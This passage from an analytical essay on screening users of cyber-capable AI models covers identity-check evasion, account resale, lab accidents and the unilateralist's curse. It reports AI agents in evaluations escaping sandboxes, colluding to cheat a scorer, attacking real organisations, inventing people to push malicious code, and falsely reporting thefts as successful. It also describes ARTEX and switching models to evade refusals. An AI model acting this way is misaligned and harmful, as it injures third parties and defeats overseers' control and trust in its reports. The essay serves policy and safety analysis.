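The panel had the advantage of hindsight, though, because it knew who the FBI's suspect was. Many people with a psychiatric history never hurt anyone, and a rule excluding everyone with such a history would remove a lot of good scientists and discourage others from seeking treatment. Ivins also passed a polygraph in 2002, and examiners saw signs of countermeasures only when they looked at the charts again after he became a suspect.

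The scientific case against him is also weaker than the FBI first suggested. Investigators searched more than 1,000 anthrax samples from laboratories for four genetic variants that they had found in the letters. The few samples with all four seemed to trace back to RMR-1029, a flask of spores that Ivins kept. In February 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences agreed that the results were consistent with the flask being the source, but found that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores in the letters came from, because the same variants might have arisen separately in another batch. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests and handled the statistics.

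Even a certain match to the flask would not have identified the sender, because more than 100 people had access to its contents. The FBI relied on other evidence to single out Ivins, such as his unusual late-night hours in the laboratory before the mailings. Some of his colleagues still doubted that he could have made the powder there without anyone noticing.

Whether or not Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the Army gave him access to anthrax for years without reading records that the panel thought should have disqualified him. If he did send them, he hid a murderous intention from almost everyone he worked with; if not, the sender was quite possibly another approved scientist.

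Intentions are much easier to hide from a company that has only an application form and some text. Anthropic reported that the state-sponsored group GTG-1002 told Claude the break-ins were defensive tests.

### One approval, many people

When a company approves an organisation, it also trusts staff it has never met. In 2025 OpenAI began verifying organisations that build software on its models. One person from each organisation showed a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, pointed out in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* that this did not verify the individual users.

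A small risk per person adds up across many teams. Suppose each member of an approved team has a one in 10,000 chance of misusing the technology in a given year. A team of 75, the most that Anthropic allows under Red Team Access, would have a 0.75% chance of at least one case. A thousand such teams would have 75,000 members and average 7.5 cases a year. If the provider checked only the person who applied for each team, it would have checked 1,000 of the 75,000 members.

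Employers can fill some of this gap because they know their staff. But the Army employed Ivins and had far more power to investigate its staff than most companies do, and it still missed his history.

The organisation may also be a front. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* relays a South Korean newspaper's report that resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business agreements with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. The claim is third-hand and concerns ordinary access to Claude, and a shell company would find it harder to get into the upper cyber tiers.

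### When someone else is using the account

An identity check is useful only while the person who passed it is the one using the account. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so brokers pay Indonesians to open accounts, buy subscriptions and complete identity checks for Chinese customers, as Cheng describes in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*.

One 24-year-old earned about $1 for an account, using an email address and payment card that the brokers supplied. A student who recruited about 20 people said each completed job paid roughly $3, which she shared with the recruit. Neither knew who would use the accounts. Face checks stopped some jobs. But Wybitul put the cost of a commercial identity check at under $2, and at these wages hiring someone to pass one costs little more.

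Other sellers keep the accounts themselves and use them to pass on customers' requests and return the answers. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes one such service, unconnected with Anthropic, that had 881 users when researchers at the identity company Okta examined it. The operator gathered a pool of accounts, partly by exploiting free credits for new customers of Amazon's cloud, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price for access to Claude.

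This undermines monitoring as well as screening. The provider sees one account making requests that may come from dozens of unconnected people, so it can't easily recognise when one of them has split an attack into harmless-looking parts. If it bans the account, the operator can move the customers to another. The operator can also read everything the customers send, which should worry anyone using such a service for confidential work.

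Many who buy access this way are developers who want a cheaper or otherwise unavailable product. Criminals can also steal a respectable user's account. In *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026), ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber response team, relayed a warning that malware on users' computers was copying *sessions*, the data that keeps a person logged in. A thief who has this data may be able to use the account without the password.

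In November 2026, Amazon described theft on a larger scale. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that criminals used AI agents, run through an attack tool called ARTEX, to steal API keys for AI models. The agents searched for poorly protected AI applications, extracted their keys and tested them. Working keys went into a shared pool, which supplied the AI access the agents needed to steal more. The operators told the agents to prefer business systems to personal projects and to grade each key by what it gave access to.

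Amazon learned this because the agents sent some of their requests, including records of their operations, to decoy systems. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) dates the captured records to between 3 October and 5 November. The records listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the criminals had not necessarily broken into all of them.

Another campaign in the same records targeted identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. The criminals used real-time *deepfake injection*, which feeds an AI-generated face into the verification software in place of the camera's picture. Exchanges use *liveness checks* against this, such as asking the customer to blink or turn their head. One exchange, MEXC, said it found 3,097 fraudulent attempts in July and August 2025, according to CCN's *Crypto Firm Reports 15% Rise in Use of Deepfakes To Bypass KYC*.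 That figure excludes any fakes it failed to detect. TechRadar's *AI-generated threats are hitting businesses harder than ever* reports that the security firm Flashpoint found more than 63,000 posts about using AI to defeat KYC checks, many advertising ready-made kits.

Some criminals get past identity checks by hijacking a real person's session, so they don't need a fake face. Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026) summarises a case that Anthropic published in September. A fraudster sent victims to a copy of a verification page, which passed everything they entered to the real one. The victims completed a genuine check with their own documents, and the fraudster took over the verified session. Fingerprint recommends checking whether the person has used the device before. It sells that kind of check, but the advice is sensible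 because the identity itself was genuine.

None of these cases shows anyone breaking into OpenAI's or Anthropic's upper cyber tiers, which are much better protected than ordinary accounts. But a thief might get past both hardware keys and lists of approved network addresses by copying a session after the owner has logged in and sending requests through the customer's own computers.

### Screening without proof of benevolence

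Supporters of screening can accept nearly all of this. They reply that a screen can be worthwhile without proving anyone's good intentions if it makes misuse harder, takes away the attacker's anonymity, and later catches some people who passed at first.

The argument that screening deters attackers by raising their costs is strong for careless or impulsive ones. A criminal can rent a stranger's Claude account for a few dollars, but may have to set up a company and hire certified testers to pass as a small security firm. Many would give up or use something else, but an intelligence service would not, and it may be the more dangerous attacker.

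Screening may deter people even when it is inaccurate. The National Research Council thought, based on field reports and indirect evidence, that polygraphs probably did discourage some bad applicants and lead others to confess. This effect depends on people believing the polygraph works. The council warned that officials who share that belief may relax their other precautions, which could leave an agency less safe than if it did not use polygraphs.

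Banks have the longest experience of using know-your-customer (KYC) checks to remove anonymity. The results are mixed, partly because many firms don't do the checks properly. For their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants seeking to set up anonymous companies and sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards require these firms to identify their customers, yet in 48% of replies the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for none. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

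A criminal who wrote to several firms would therefore have found a careless one quickly. Far fewer companies provide the most capable AI models, so regulators could check them all more easily. But resellers give customers many more places to buy access, and some exist to avoid the checks.

KYC checks seem to have little effect on crime for the money spent. In 2020 the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that the world's rules against money laundering, of which KYC checks are a central part, led authorities to recover about 0.1% of criminal funds. He put the cost to businesses at more than 100 times the amount recovered. These estimates make it hard to argue that checking identities will stop most determined criminals, but they don't show that KYC checks are useless, because they leave out crimes that the rules deterred and cases in which bank records helped to convict someone.

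Repeating checks more often shortens the time that a user who turns harmful after approval goes uncaught. Suppose an approved user turns harmful at a random time, the provider checks everyone once every T years, and each check catches a harmful user with probability c. The provider then takes T(1/c − 1/2) years on average to catch that user. If each check catches half of harmful users, the average is 15 years with a check every ten years and a month and a half with a check every month.

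Repeating a check helps only if a user who passes one check could fail the next. If a user has no criminal record, the provider can search for one every day and learn nothing new.

The US government's experience with security clearances supports both the argument and this objection to it. In August 2013 Aaron Alexis, a Navy contractor, told police in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices. The government reviewed clearances of his type only once every ten years, and his was still valid when he shot and killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard the following month. The government has since moved to *continuous vetting*, in which computers regularly check the criminal, financial and other records of everyone with a clearance. The Department of Defense had enrolled all its cleared staff by late 2021.

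Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance but shared classified documents in an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. His supervisors had noticed useful warning signs that weren't in any database. They had seen him taking notes on intelligence unrelated to his job and had told him to stop, but he kept his access. An Air Force investigation found that some people in his unit had deliberately not reported everything they knew.

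Record checks are cheap enough to run on millions of people, but Teixeira's misuse of his access was seen by colleagues who worked in the same building. An AI company could ask approved organisations to report such concerns and suspend a user while it investigates. If an independent researcher works alone, there may be nobody to make the report. The company can confirm every month that the same person still holds the security key, but it will have to judge their intentions from what they ask the model to do.

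## Are good intentions enough?

If screening kept out everyone who meant harm, and no approved user later turned harmful, deliberate misuse would stop. Some danger would remain, because well-meaning people have accidents and make bad decisions, and an AI agent working for them can do things they never asked for.

### Laboratory escapes

The SARS epidemic killed nearly 800 people before the World Health Organization declared it contained in July 2003. Over the following nine months, people caught the virus in laboratories in three places.

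A graduate student in Singapore caught SARS while studying West Nile virus. An international panel found that poor laboratory procedures had let the SARS virus contaminate his samples. Then in December, a senior scientist in Taiwan caught SARS after cleaning up spilled waste in a high-security laboratory without proper protection. He flew to a conference in Singapore before he fell ill. Neither man infected anyone else.

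The third escape, in Beijing in the spring of 2004, was worse. Two researchers at China's National Institute of Virology caught SARS separately, although neither worked with the live virus. Chinese investigators concluded that staff had treated a batch of virus to kill it, failed to check properly that it was dead, and then used it in an ordinary laboratory. One of the two researchers, a graduate student, infected a nurse and her own mother, who died. Nine people fell ill before quarantine ended the outbreak.

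The students in Singapore and Beijing didn't know they were handling live SARS virus, so no test of their character would have helped. The scientist in Taiwan broke safety rules, and a screen for reliability might have excluded him, but he was an experienced specialist, the kind of person most screeners look for. The number of cases was small partly by luck, because people with SARS mostly infect others once they are visibly ill, so health workers could find and isolate them. A virus that spread before symptoms appeared would have been much harder to stop.

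Foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, sheep and pigs, escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England in 2007. A government-funded research institute shared the site with Merial, a company that made vaccines against the disease. That August, cattle on a nearby farm fell ill with a laboratory strain that no longer circulated among animals.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that the virus had probably leaked from the site's drains. Merial treated its waste water with chemicals, but some live virus survived and had to pass through old, damaged pipes to reach a second treatment plant, which was supposed to kill it. Heavy rain that summer probably brought the virus to the surface, and lorries from building work then carried contaminated mud past the farm. The organisations involved had disagreed about who should maintain the pipes. The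 outbreak reached eight farms and cost the government about £47 million.

The arithmetic for accidents is the same as for harmful users. In an invented example, if 1,000 laboratories each have a one in 1,000 chance of an escape in a given year, the chance of at least one escape is 63%. Checking the staff's intentions doesn't change that, but admitting only 100 laboratories would reduce it to 9.5%. A strict screen can therefore prevent accidents by turning people away, even if it is inaccurate.

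### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can also cause harm by acting deliberately but misjudging the effects. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg show that this becomes more likely as more people are able to act alone. In one of their hypothetical examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think that publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and makes it public by mentioning it at a conference.

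Suppose an act would be harmful, and each of N well-meaning people has a probability q of wrongly judging it beneficial. If they judge independently and anyone who approves goes ahead, the chance that somebody acts is 1−(1−q)^N, the same formula as for harmful users. If q is 5%, that chance is about 64% with 20 people and over 99% with 100. The risk grows with the group even if its members are no less careful or kind, because the most optimistic person decides whether the act happens.

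Something like this happened in early nuclear physics. In 1939 Leo Szilard, the physicist in Bostrom's imaginary history of easy nuclear weapons, did ask colleagues to stop publishing work on chain reactions. Several in the United States agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not. In April it published an estimate of how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, which helps determine whether a chain reaction is possible. Within weeks German scientists had written to their government about uranium. One group's decision was enough to defeat everyone else's restraint, though it's hard to say how much harm the paper did, since Germany never built a bomb.

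Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They describe three ways to follow it:

- People can share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. This helps most when the disagreement comes from one person knowing something the others don't.
- If they can't talk, each can allow for the likelihood that whoever is keenest to act has made the biggest mistake, and demand stronger evidence. In a group of 20, each would have to reduce the chance of wrongly acting from 5% to about 0.26% to bring the group's chance back down to 5%.
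- They can defer to a vote, a regulator or some other procedure, even when they still think it has reached the wrong answer.

Deference can also block good acts. New ideas often look wrong to most people at first, and a whistleblower who waited for colleagues' approval might never speak up. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe the reverse of the curse, in which any one member of a group can veto an act. If each of 20 people has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a good act harmful, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will block it.

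Deference has a larger downside under some rules than others. The table compares three rules for a group of 20. In the middle column, the act is harmful and each person has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. In the last column, the act is good but unfamiliar, and each person has only a 40% chance of seeing that it is good.

| Who must approve | Chance that the harmful act goes ahead | Chance that the good act goes ahead |
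|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| Any three people | 8% | 99.6% |
| A majority | Less than one in a billion | 13% |

With these numbers, majority voting is far too cautious, and asking for two colleagues' agreement removes most of the danger with almost no downside. This assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all 20 had read the same flawed study, they would tend to be wrong together, so neither the size of the group nor the voting rule would matter much.

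Vetted access creates groups of this sort, since each approved user can decide alone whether to test a system or publish an attack. Anthropic applies a modest version of the remedy by requiring red teams to get advance approval from someone with authority over the systems they attack.

### AI agents that left their test environments

Before deciding who may use a model, AI companies test how well it can attack computers. In a common test called capture-the-flag, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that ordinary customers get, so that they can measure what the model can do. In 2026, models in several of these tests reached real systems.

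The largest case was at OpenAI, whose report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a cyber evaluation got round controls meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. In July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and obtained some private data and many passwords and keys. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

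METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The motive that appeared most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

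The agents gained nothing from the attack. According to OpenAI, most of them already had the answers by cheating, but they had read a public description of the test and expected the scorer to reject answers they hadn't found in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were found. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

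OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. Staff who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was, so they repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, but OpenAI didn't connect them to the attack until 20 July. By late August, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at spotting this kind of behaviour. It believes this improved system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that doesn't show that the monitoring it had in July would have worked. METR and Redwood did not examine OpenAI's safeguards.

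OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

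In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database of several hundred records. It recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Claude then used a security company's stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, but stopped when it realised that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

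Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised that view in September, and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

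The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the test environments more than the models, because the same outside partner built all four environments. This explanation fits Anthropic's view that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and they found a way out.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of one challenge in July. AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented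 several people to press for its approval, but the project's maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert and has found no resulting harm, though AISI says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

| Who ran the tests | Internet access | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but the agents got round the block | A security alert, about a week after the break-in |
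| Anthropic and Irregular | Open by mistake | A review of old records, up to seven months later |
| AISI | Open on purpose | A security alert, three days after the behaviour began |

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. These results show that the models were not simply confused about what was real. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed undesired behaviour by AI agents.

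Newer models seem to behave better. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic published in November, in which models did routine tasks in deliberately weakened environments. Mythos 5 misused resources outside its permitted area in 25.8% of scenarios, while Anthropic's newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. Even a 1% rate would mean about 100 cases in 10,000 such tasks. The weakened environments make the test a poor guide to everyday use, but Anthropic itself advises developers not to treat a model's behaviour as a security control.

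### Screening people or limiting systems

The testers at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI would have passed almost any screen. They worked for the developers or for a government, and were testing how dangerous the models were. They had weaker safeguards than the public because others trusted them. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in detail. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. Vetted access programmes also give approved users looser safeguards, so they need some other limit on what the model can reach.

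AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. It no longer gives agents internet access by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The laboratory cases also support building safeguards into systems. In Beijing, a reliable test that the virus was dead would have protected everyone in the building, whoever had prepared the virus. At Pirbright, intact pipes would have kept the virus in. In the unilateralist's curse, the danger comes from people's decisions, but the remedy is still to let fewer people act alone, or to require a second approval before they act, rather than to find better people.

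Screening is still useful. Somebody who wants to cause a pandemic will look for the worst pathogen and try again after a failure, while an accident involves whatever pathogen is in the laboratory. Screening that stops even a few such people could therefore prevent far more harm than replacing a laboratory's drains.

Containment depends on people to build it correctly and pay for repairs. It is therefore more useful for screeners to examine whether an organisation can contain a dangerous technology than to examine its motives. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. For its Red Team tier, it asks customers to attest that they limit outgoing network connections. An honest attestation can still be wrong, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that their own test environment was connected to the internet.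 It would be safer to try to reach the internet from inside the environment before switching off the model's safeguards.

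## How long can restricted access last?

Screening customers and monitoring what they do both depend on the provider controlling the supply of the technology. OpenAI can deny an applicant access to GPT‑6 Cyber, but this protects nobody if the applicant can get an equally capable model elsewhere. OpenAI could not monitor any resulting attack either, because the requests would never reach its servers.

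A provider can lose control of the supply in three ways:

- Somebody gets into the restricted system without permission, or steals a copy of it.
- A rival supplier offers something similar under weaker rules.
- A developer publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities.

A provider can usually shut out an intruder, and a government can sometimes make a rival tighten its rules. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and a stolen copy of a closed model would be just as hard to recover.

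Control lasts longer when the technology needs something that is hard to make. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, from 1945 to 1949, and spies helped the Soviet Union catch up. Yet by most experts' count, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, largely because the material for a bomb is hard to produce. Training a leading AI model is also expensive and difficult, but once a developer publishes the finished model, everyone else can skip that work.

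### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its first Glasswing partners in early April 2026. On 21 April Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that a small group of unauthorised users had got access to the model.

The next day, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's computing environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic uses a few such vendors to help develop its models. It had so far detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems.

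Bloomberg gave a much more detailed account, which Tom's Hardware retells in *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used their existing access to get into the model, then let colleagues use it. The group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models, which it had learned from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The group reportedly asked Mythos only for simple things such as websites, and avoided cybersecurity so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

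Tom's Hardware presents most of this as fact, but Anthropic did not confirm who the users were, how they found the model or what they did with it in its statement to CBS News. The suggestion that the breach may also have exposed other Anthropic models has even less support. Neither article reports that anyone copied the model's parameters. If nobody did, Anthropic could end the group's access by closing the route the group had used.

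If Bloomberg was right, a group got round the restrictions within about two weeks of the launch. Anthropic's checks on its Glasswing partners would have made no difference, because the group never applied to be a partner. Classifiers that detect attack code would probably have missed the group too, since a request for a website looks harmless. The provider would have needed to notice who was sending the requests, or from where.

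### Rival suppliers and open-weight models

Even with perfect security, a developer keeps its lead only until others catch up. In June 2026 Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. By that forecast, they would catch up between December 2026 and June 2027, about eight to fourteen months after the first partners received Mythos Preview.

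Estimates of the lag for open-weight models are shorter. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated it at about four months. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Counting from April, AISI's estimate would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

The dates are extrapolated, so they do not show that any open-weight model had matched Mythos by then. If Mythos was an unusually large advance, the average lag would underestimate how long it takes to match. A model can also equal another on short tests and still be worse at a long operation against a real network. Anthropic's forecast conflicts with the estimates less than it appears to, because it concerns when many companies will catch up, while the lag for open-weight models depends on the first such model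 to catch up.

Rivals can catch up faster by *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In September, three US agencies accused Chinese companies of having done this to American models since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the accused include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies said the companies had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength.

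If the agencies are right, vetted access could protect and lengthen a developer's lead as well as keep attackers out. Rivals have far fewer chances to collect a model's answers when the developer offers it to 200 checked organisations than when it sells subscriptions to everybody. The effect is probably limited, because rivals can still learn from the developer's public models, which may be only slightly less capable.

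Even a less capable rival can weaken the restrictions on the best model if it is good enough for what the attacker wants and less likely to refuse. The spread of ARTEX in the autumn of 2026 is the best-documented example.

### ARTEX

Criminals used a tool called ARTEX to steal AI keys in the campaign Amazon observed. A developer using the name Autumn‑27 published it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, on 26 July 2026. It was meant for *penetration testing*, which is attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

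ARTEX is a *harness*, software that gives an AI model tools and organises its work (iTnews, *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*). It contains no model itself, so the operator connects one of their choice, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and then names a target and a goal.

In ARTEX, one model breaks the goal into objectives that the system can check. "Planner" agents decide on the next steps, "worker" agents carry them out, and a "reporter" agent writes up how to repeat any successful attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* takes this description from Microsoft. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* says that an operator can give the agents rules about which systems they may attack, but that ARTEX doesn't technically enforce them. Whether an agent follows these rules depends on the model and how the operator has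 set it up.

On 13 November, the FBI warned that people with "minimal technical expertise" could use ARTEX to run complex attacks on many targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In a case Microsoft described, an agent took five minutes to go from searching GitHub for leaked passwords and keys to stealing data.

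The alert covers banking, defence, energy, health care and several other industries. But IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* notes that the alert doesn't identify any hospital or government department that attackers definitely breached with ARTEX. The clearest harm the alert describes is the theft of personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

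#### What attackers achieved, and with which models

The security firm Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose owners had accidentally left their databases open. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) summarises what the databases contained, including the operators' instructions and the agents' own records.

In one case, an operator wanted certificates that let people install iPhone apps from outside Apple's App Store. For about two weeks, two ARTEX installations attacked ten shops that sold them. The operator mostly asked how things were going. The agents stole more than 300 certificates along with their passwords, though only three passed every check of whether they would work. Check Point estimated that the AI models cost between $700 and $1,500.

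Another operator told agents to steal cryptocurrency and gave them 292 objectives. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and found serious flaws, but the operator made no money. Some agents reported a successful theft because a server had returned "success", although the operator's wallet was still empty.

Chinese models were the most common on the ten installations, especially the DeepSeek Flash family. Three installations had American models set up. Check Point saw safeguards interrupt an attack only when an operator was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to Chinese models that were less likely to refuse. The FBI attributed DeepSeek's popularity to its ability, its low cost, and its lack of visible safeguards when an operator described the work as penetration testing.

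Ten installations are a small sample, and their owners left them exposed. More careful attackers may prefer different models. American safeguards also did not keep every attacker away from American models. The person who attacked the South Korean banks mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but also ran Anthropic's Claude Code and xAI's Grok, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*.

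The operator who left Opus 5.5 illustrates what a single provider can do. Anthropic's safeguards worked, but the attacks could continue with another company's model. The attacks may have been less effective as a result, although Check Point's published findings do not measure this.

#### Why withdrawing the code did not work

The security firm CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to the South Korean attacks on 7 October, and Autumn‑27 withdrew the code the next day. Reuters' *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* reports that the developer opposed illegal use of the tool and denied responsibility for it.

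By the time ARTEX's code had been public for 74 days, GitHub users had made more than 12,000 *forks*, copies that their owners can change and develop separately, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Anyone with a copy could keep using it, and several people published new versions. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that one fork, AntiFox, was used in attacks on companies' Amazon cloud accounts. A paid edition called ARTEX PRO is also on sale.

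The security firm Infrawatch saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply at the start of November, several weeks after the developer withdrew the original. By late November it had counted more than 130 variants.

The total number of users is uncertain. Check Point found 1,608 live installations that anyone could reach over the internet. Another firm, Censys, counted 1,465, but about 650 of those were nearly identical machines in two blocks of hosting, leaving roughly 815 that looked distinct. Of the 1,465, 155 also ran other software that Censys classes as a threat, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. Many more installations are probably hidden behind firewalls.

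Nobody knows how many of these belong to criminals. One user was a security researcher who was testing AI models. During the testing, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into an application belonging to WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers. The researcher admitted this and deleted the data. WorkOS has since started using ARTEX to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

### Who was behind the attacks

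Several companies independently recovered the agents' instructions and records, which is strong evidence that attackers used ARTEX, but the evidence about who those attackers were is weaker.

| Campaign | What investigators found | What remains disputed or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | Theft of data about some 67,000 people | CrowdStrike suspects a 26-year-old in China |
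| ConnectWise, an IT services company | Attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems | Microsoft blames Storm‑0940, a group it calls aligned with the Chinese state |
| More than 200 organisations, from 17 October | Activity by intruders inside nine of them | CrowdStrike blames a China-linked group, VAPOR PANDA, and told a reporter that about 140 were compromised |
| Theft of keys for AI models | Agents' records, which reached Amazon's decoy systems | Amazon links several groups to China with moderate confidence |

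CrowdStrike's suspicion about who carried out the South Korean attacks is based partly on a user's conversation with an AI model about writing a CV. The user gave their age as 26 and their home as Maoming, a city in southern China, and a Telegram name matched one the attacker had used. CrowdStrike warned that it could not confirm that this person was the attacker, according to 윤 (2026) in *20대 중국계 해커” 분석에 中 “해킹 반대” 원론 입장*. It thinks the attacker was probably an individual, not a confirmed state group.

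Amazon relied on clues such as instructions in simplified Chinese, computers set to Chinese time and the choice of targets, according to Cybernews. These clues are reasonable evidence of where an operator comes from, though an attacker could fake some of them. They are much weaker evidence that a government gave the orders. Amazon also could not verify what the agents claimed to have done on systems it wasn't monitoring.

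In November Microsoft named six groups that had adopted ARTEX, four from China and two from North Korea. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) lists among them Salt Typhoon, which had earlier broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies. China denies involvement in these attacks. Its foreign ministry dismissed CrowdStrike's report, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM rejects CrowdStrike hacking claims, urges global AI cybersecurity rules*, and its embassy in Washington rejected Microsoft's claims about ConnectWise.

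Some figures also sound worse than they are. Shivam reports that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but Microsoft counted attempts to sign in and said most of the targeting failed. Microsoft also cautioned that even a successful sign-in doesn't mean the attackers took any data, according to Singh (2026) in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*. CrowdStrike's figure of 140 compromised organisations includes cases it had only moderate confidence in, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

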